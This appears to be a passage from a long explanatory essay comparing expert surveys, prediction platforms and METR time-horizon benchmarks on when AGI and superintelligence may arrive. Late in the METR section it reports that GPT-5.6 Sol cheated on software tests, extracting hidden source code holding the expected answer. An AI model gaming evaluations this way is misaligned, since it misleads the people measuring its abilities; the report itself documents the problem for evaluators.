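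The answers about technological progress seem odd next to those about superintelligence. The median respondent gave an 80 percent chance of dramatically faster progress within thirty years of HLMI, but only a 60 percent chance of vastly better AI. Some difference makes sense, since a million copies of a human-level researcher could speed up science without any of them being a genius. But if progress became ten times faster ten years after HLMI, the next twenty years would contain two centuries of progress at the old rate. Anyone who expects that and still doubts that machines will be vastly better than people must think ability has some ceiling, or take "vastly" to mean a very large gap. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

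Between 2016 and 2023, respondents' dates for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier, but their views on what would follow it hardly changed. Only one median on that question changed, rising from 50 to 60 percent before ChatGPT came out. The new language models probably gave researchers a reason to revise when HLMI would arrive but much less evidence about what would happen afterwards, though researchers may instead have a settled opinion about takeoff. The medians also stayed at round numbers for seven years, which suggests that many respondents were guessing. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial credence.

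### How much of Gates's gap this covers

All these answers count from human level, which is later than "a lot of jobs". Even Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, the easiest of these standards to meet, requires machines to manage most professions. Gates's gap also includes the time from "a lot of jobs" to human level, which has to be added to these answers.

That first part lasts about 17 years, counted from 2025 to AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI. Under the two assumptions above, the 2023 answers imply a 50% chance of superintelligence by 17 or 24 years after HLMI. The whole gap would then last 34 to 41 years and end between 2059 and 2066, which agrees well with "a few decades".

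This sum is rough, because medians do not strictly add up and people who expect HLMI early may also expect a fast takeoff. It is more useful for showing how much each stage contributes to the gap. Even if the takeoff lasted only two years, to which the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance, the gap would be 19 years. If HLMI arrived in 2030 and the takeoff took as long as these researchers expected, the gap would be 22 to 29 years. Both stages would have to be shorter than they expected for the gap to shrink to a few years.

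### Etzioni's poll and what it shows about worry

Two other polls asked when superintelligence would arrive, without asking about the time since HLMI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, organised the earlier one because he doubted that Bostrom's figures reflected the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the details. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for long and significant contributions to AI. It asked them when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied:

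| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The survey's respondents were eminent, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig according to Walsh, but its answer options were poorly chosen. "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Müller and Bostrom had already observed that predictions about AI cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked, which is just where this option begins.

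Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked nobody about a threat, and pointed out that Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and was worried. Bostrom thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm directly, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

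When a danger will arrive and whether it deserves attention now are separate questions. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's inference to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away. Gates is another counterexample, since he was already concerned in 2015 about a danger he placed decades away. Dafoe was not neutral, as he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but that doesn't affect the argument.

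They overstated one point when they wrote that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Those 60 Fellows had picked a period from a short list, which shows that they expected superintelligence but not that they considered it certain.

The claim that the two surveys agree is better supported. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 and of superintelligence within thirty years after that, or by roughly 2080. Anyone with that view would have chosen the third option in Etzioni's survey. In his November 2016 response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that many details were still in dispute.

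### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers also asked about superintelligence, defined as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a broad range of intellectual fields. Playtech reports that 5.9 percent thought it already existed, 20.6 percent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 percent thought it would take more than 25 years. In Etzioni's earlier poll, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, but the two samples have little in common. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints, and 44 percent of its respondents were in Europe. With about a hundred answers, each respondent accounts for about one percentage point, and nothing suggests that the respondents represent the field.

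The poll is still informative about the gap because it asked the same people about both AGI and superintelligence. About 23 of them thought that AGI already existed, but only six thought that superintelligence did, so at least 17 believe that the interval between the two has already begun. About 27 thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, and most of them do not think that this has produced superintelligence yet.

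Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent of the researchers also thought superintelligence would need a scientific breakthrough, compared with 52.4 percent for AGI. About one in six researchers make up the difference, and in their view current methods might reach human level and then stall. The stall would last until the breakthrough came, and no one can predict when that would be.

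## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and their record

Organisers of forecasting panels and prediction platforms put the same questions to the same people again after some months, specify in advance what would settle each question, and score the answers once the outcome is clear. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys gave their dates only once, and nobody will score them. Panels and platforms also recruit superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, were unusually accurate. Even so, the experts on one large panel and the users of the best-known platform disagree by about twenty years on when AGI will arrive.

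### Repeated questions and scores

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked its panel how much AI would matter by 2040, and it asked again nine months later. Panelists used a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the differences reflect changes of opinion rather than a change in who answered. Both averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

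Scoring gives people a reason to report what they actually believe. Under a common rule, the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event the probability p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. If she privately thinks the chance is q, she should expect a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction costs her points on average.

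An organiser can grade forecasts of next December's test scores in January, but would have to wait until 2050 to find out whether a forecast of AGI in 2050 was right. Metaculus, the prediction platform, will keep its two AGI questions open until the end of the 2100s if necessary. The credibility of the long-range dates therefore depends on the same forecasters' record on short-range questions.

### The institute's panel and its AGI date

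The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and AI policy specialists who make forecasts every month, alongside about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Only 20 of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began, so LEAP, like the AI Impacts surveys, includes few of the people who see new models first.

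In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

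The second condition matters for jobs because a system that handled invoices better than nine in ten clerks, but at four times a clerk's wage, could count towards AGI even though installing it would not save a firm money. LEAP's standard is easier to meet than HLMI, the AI Impacts milestone, which requires machines to be cheaper than people and to do physical work too.

The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happened by then, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

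LEAP's experts thus expect an easier milestone to arrive later than 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI. The wording "every primarily non-physical occupation" may explain part of the gap, since AI Impacts' respondents also gave much later dates when asked about occupations. The need for a majority to agree also adds some delay. The definition is slightly unclear too, because a footnote to the institute's post describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is close to what many authors call superintelligence. Any panelists who had that higher standard in mind would have given later dates.

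Taken at face value, a date of 2050 is consistent with Gates's view. If machines began to do many jobs around 2025, the first part of the gap he described would last 25 years, and any time needed for a takeoff would add to that.

### What the condition does to the year

The 2050 date leaves out every future in which the panel never agrees that AGI has arrived before 2100. To put those futures back, multiply the conditional probabilities by the 80 percent chance that the condition holds:

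| By the year | Chance if agreed AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75 = 60% |

The overall chance passes 50 percent around 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is only approximate because it treats the medians as if they all came from one person, but it shows that the condition makes the headline date about seven years earlier than an ordinary "even odds" date.

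A conditional year can also make very different forecasts look alike. Someone who is certain of AGI this century and someone who gives it a 40 percent chance can both answer "2050, if it happens". The second person's probability never reaches 50 percent, but a newspaper that printed only the year would report that the two agree.

### Asking what the panel will say

The institute asks about its panelists' future opinions because there is no other way to settle whether AGI has arrived. In one of LEAP's first questions, for example, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute's first report presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share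 of panelists who would choose that scenario.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, questioned that reading, since a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. She expects 85 percent of her colleagues to recognise it if it comes, and 15 percent to see it even if it does not. The share she should forecast is

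0.20 × 85 + 0.80 × 15 = 29 percent

although she thinks rapid progress only 20 percent likely. Another writer worked through the problem in detail and took it up with the institute, which corrected the text. The report now gives 23 percent as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

The new wording corrected the report but not the answers already given. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23 percent mixes answers to different questions. The institute asked the question this way because it can count votes in 2030 but cannot measure "rapid progress". It also pointed out, fairly, that its main findings did not rest on this question alone. Asking panelists separately for their own probability and for the expected vote would have avoided the confusion and still allowed the institute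 to score the forecasts.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described something near AGI, so sceptics had no suitable option. Respondents had to pick the best match of the three scenarios, so those who chose "slow" could have expected anything from steady progress to none.

The 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes. But the answer is still a forecast of opinion. Experts can disagree for years about whether something counts as AGI, as suggested by the Cybernews poll, in which about a fifth of researchers said AGI already exists. If agreement comes five years after the technology, a median of 2050 for agreement implies a system built in about 2045.

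### Metaculus and its two kinds of AGI

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution over possible dates, and the site combines the distributions into a community forecast that changes as people revise their answers. Its two questions about AGI have very different requirements.

A user named Anthony posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. A single system must pass the kind of Turing test that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. It must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training. The Decoder adds that the system must explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and be able to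 explain how it works.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher standard. Its criteria, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try their best to identify the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, and average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions across many subjects.

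Neither standard involves jobs. A machine could pass the weak test without being able to do an invoice clerk's work, or do that work perfectly and fail at *Montezuma's Revenge*. Somebody also has to build one system that does all these things and demonstrate it publicly, and a company with a profitable accounting program has little reason to teach it an old video game. The dates are forecasts of these demonstrations, so they could easily be later than the arrival of the abilities that interest most readers.

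The medians moved a good deal between the end of 2024 and October 2026.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 | Jan 2032 | 42.2 |
| Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 | |
| Jul 2025 | | | 29.9 |
| Late Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 32.8 |
| Mar 2026 | | Sep 2032 | |
| Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 | 28.1 |

The forecast date for general AI moved almost two years earlier in the first two months of this period, then more than three years later, and has since moved two and a half years earlier. Overall it moved only fourteen months earlier, so the shifts over a few months were a poor guide to the longer trend. The forecast date for weak AGI moved nine months later over the same period, a little under half the time that had passed, so the wait users expected still shrank, but by less than the time that had passed.

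The last column comes from *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), which bears directly on Gates's gap because it asks for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The latest median, from 357 forecasters, is 28.1 months, with the middle half of the probability between 8.45 and 117 months. The forecasters therefore give about a one in four chance to a gap of ten years or more. In July 2025, when the upper quartile was almost the same, Metaculus showed a 12 percent chance of a gap longer than fifty years. Together, these figures put the probability of "a few decades" or longer somewhere between 12 and 25 percent.

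AI Impacts' median respondent gave superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of HLMI. Metaculus users forecast a much shorter interval than these researchers, even though they count from a much lower level of ability, which should make the interval longer. The definitions therefore cannot explain the difference. Metaculus users, or at least the few hundred who chose to answer this question, expect faster progress after human level.

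Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, which requires a machine that can chat for two hours and build a model car. Medians from different groups of forecasters cannot be added exactly, and the robotics requirement probably makes the general AI date later. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat the two questions as successive steps on one path.

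In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that 39.7 percent of Americans will be in work five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years. Only 28 people had answered. If both this forecast and the 28-month forecast were right, superintelligence would arrive while a large part of the population still had jobs, and Gates's order of events would hold only under a modest reading of "a lot of jobs".

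### Forecasts that were too slow

Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events less than a year away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That record gives little reason to trust the dates they forecast in the 2040s.

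The institute has a longer test from an earlier project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

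| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Under the Brier rule, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, a forecast of 2.3 percent for an event that happens scores 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6 percent scores 0.84. The experts did better, but their score was still poor.

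The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They therefore did not underestimate technology in general, so their errors about AI need a more specific explanation. Individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules.

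LEAP's panelists also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

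The forecasts from the spring 2026 wave went out of date almost as quickly. The institute asked about time horizons as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

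Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, since both double the score. But the smaller rise looks trivial, and forecasters who add a couple of points a year will fall far behind.

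His verdict calls for some caution. In March 2025 he had published a case for AGI by 2030, which gave him a stake in the outcome, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he lists his own mistaken forecasts, and the institute's figures support him on benchmarks. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Some long-range forecasts now look too late as well. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need and when developers could afford it, which gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her conclusion twenty years too late, while praising most of her assumptions. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score her forecast yet. The verdict compares it with newer forecasts, which may be right but are also untested.

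### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Metaculus users have made the opposite mistake, forecasting weak AGI too early. In 2023 their median date was January 2026, according to The Decoder, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open when that date passed. The users had either overreacted to a year of striking progress or paid too little attention to the specific demonstrations the question requires.

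Leaders of AI companies have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. The site covers the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be wrong, so its ratio is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd is kinder to the company leaders, and thinks anyone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

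A more systematic test is *AI Digest*'s survey of 421 volunteers, who forecast at the start of 2025 how far AI would advance that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts' reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
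| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers expected rapid progress, and their benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of the 2022 tournament's participants, partly because they were looking only a year ahead. They still underestimated revenue by half. They overestimated software repair and public concern, so their optimism about AI did not lead to errors in only one direction.

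This evidence does not show that the early AGI dates are right and the late ones wrong. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views about long-term risks. Someone can predict next year's test scores perfectly and still be wrong about how many more steps AI needs to get from those tests to doing every office job. The record is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to move an AGI forecast from 2050 to 2030.

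### Why two estimates differ by twenty years

The Metaculus forecast for general AI is November 2030, while LEAP's experts give 2050. Some or all of this twenty-year gap may come from how the two figures were produced rather than from disagreement about progress.

| Source of the difference | Metaculus: November 2030 | LEAP experts: 2050 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | One system passes a Turing test, does well in exams and builds a model car | A system beats strong professionals in every desk occupation at up to five times their cost, and most panelists agree that it does | Probably makes LEAP later, by an unknown amount |
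| Conditioning | None | Counts only futures with agreed AGI before 2100 | Hides about 7 years; without it the distance is about 27 |
| Sample | About 1,900 volunteers | Invited experts | Perhaps a decade, judging by a similar comparison |
| Belief about progress | General AI within about four years | AGI in about a quarter of a century | Whatever remains, much of it tied up with the sample |

The LEAP and Metaculus definitions are hard to compare because only Metaculus's requires a robot and only LEAP's requires something like professional competence in law or accounting. On Metaculus, the forecast date for general AI is about three years later than the one for weakly general AI. AI Impacts' respondents put 56 years between two milestones that ought to coincide, so wording alone can produce a difference far larger than twenty years.

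The *AI Digest* survey allows a closer comparison of the effect of the sample, because its volunteers answered a question about HLMI in AI Impacts' own words at almost the same time as AI Impacts' latest respondents. Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, while the combined date for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed was 2042. The gap is about twelve years, though the two teams combined their answers differently. The volunteers came mostly through *AI Digest*'s newsletter and its posts on X, and people who follow such sources tend to expect advanced AI soon.

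The conditions that an early forecast assumes can also make its date earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to outclass the best human AI researchers in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development. A reader who thinks a slowdown is likely would expect a later date, just as LEAP's 2050 date would be later if it included the futures in which AGI never comes.

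The remaining disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, and LEAP's answers help show where it lies. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between that milestone and AGI, whereas Metaculus users expect general AI around the time LEAP's experts expect only the milestone. If AI reaches the milestone in 2027, the experts' date for it will have been too late, but their twenty-year gap could still be right if AI that can finish a day's coding remains poor at most other office work.

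## Tests of how much paid work AI can do

LEAP's experts and Metaculus users disagree about how soon AGI will follow once AI can finish a day's software task. That milestone comes from METR's time horizons, which have grown so regularly that many of the shortest timelines rely on them. Other tests use work that somebody paid for, or count how often AI finishes the assignments that staff at AI companies give it. AI's results on these tests are often much less impressive. The difference matters for Gates's order because it affects whether AI will be able to do most jobs much earlier than it matches people in general, or only at about the same time.

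### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For the remaining tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates.

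METR then connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools, and tests the setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model makes six separate attempts at each task in the main set, and a program scores each attempt. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

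odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When b is 1, the odds halve each time the task doubles in length. A model with h = 4 hours would then do as follows:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
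| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This model has a 50 percent time horizon of four hours and an 80 percent time horizon of one hour. Both figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. AI is usually several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes.

A model with a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of a given length may also do some of them reliably and consistently fail at others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could gradually learn which tasks to give such a system, which makes it more useful than you would expect from its average success rate.

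### The series up to 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 later models. The table combines some of these horizons with two newer results.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
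|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
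| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, so the January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He points out that the interval is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

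METR's estimate of how fast the horizon doubles depends on the year its trend line starts. The doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, put the current doubling time within that range, at 4 and 4.5 months. Both had previously used 5.5 months.

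The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper for the same models, lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

### Where the test stops working

METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks. By February 2026 it was running out of such tasks, and METR (2026) described its suite as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It warns that it can't reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours with this suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier suite, counted only 14 tasks in the shorter range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's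 horizon considerably.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

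METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the team added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models were weaker at work that needs judgment. For example, METR had them design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

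Computers can check code and mathematics, so developers can train models on millions of attempts at these problems. Developers can't train models this way to choose research directions, because it may take a year to find out whether a choice was good. The old suite consisted of tasks that a program could score, and this kind of training improves performance most on those tasks.

### From three hours to a working year

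For forecasts about jobs, the 80 percent horizon is more useful than the 50 percent one, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. It stood at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo thinks AI could replace a company's software engineers at an 80 percent horizon of about a year, and until Opus 4.6 impressed him he had thought it would take three. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of

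2,000 / 3.1 ≈ 645 ≈ 2^9.3

which is a little over nine doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.3 years | August 2028 |
| 4 months | 3.1 years | June 2029 |
| 7 months | 5.4 years | October 2031 |

If the trend holds, even the slowest of the three rates gives a date almost two decades before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. But the calculation depends on several assumptions.

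The extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares this to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. METR replies that an exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That describes the past fairly, but a curve that will level off can look exponential until it does. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

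The calculation also assumes that "one-year task" is a meaningful category. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Nobody has timed a group of paid engineers each spending a year on the same indivisible project. Forecasters have to guess how much harder such a project is than a day's work, and the difference could be much larger or much smaller than the trend implies.

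Software may also be a poor guide to other work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so if horizons for these tasks also doubled every four months, they would trail those for software by about two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

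Those measurements are old, and AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

The level of reliability also matters, and a long horizon can be the wrong thing to ask for. An invoice clerk's year consists of thousands of tasks that take about ten minutes. No firm would let a program get a fifth of them wrong, so it might want 99 percent. With b = 1, a success rate of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, and a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours reaches those odds on tasks of

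16 × 60 / 99 ≈ 10 minutes

By this rough calculation, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon would already be long enough for the clerk's invoices if her work resembled METR's tasks. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon accurately.

The clerk's work probably doesn't resemble METR's tasks. METR's times are for a newcomer or freelancer who doesn't know the project, whereas the clerk knows her suppliers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores the result, nobody else is involved, resources rarely run short, a single mistake seldom ruins everything, and the environment doesn't change while the model works. Epoch AI raised the same problem by pointing out that when AI had a time horizon of about an hour, people still wrote billions of emails themselves,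 although most emails take much less than an hour.

### Two tests of paid work

GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI) and the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI), both published in autumn 2025, are based on work that people do for a living. A reader could have concluded from GDPval's first results that AI was about to match office professionals, and from the Remote Labor Index's that it could hardly do any paid work.

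For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A task takes a person about seven hours on average and comes with the files needed to do it. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer or whether the two are equally good.

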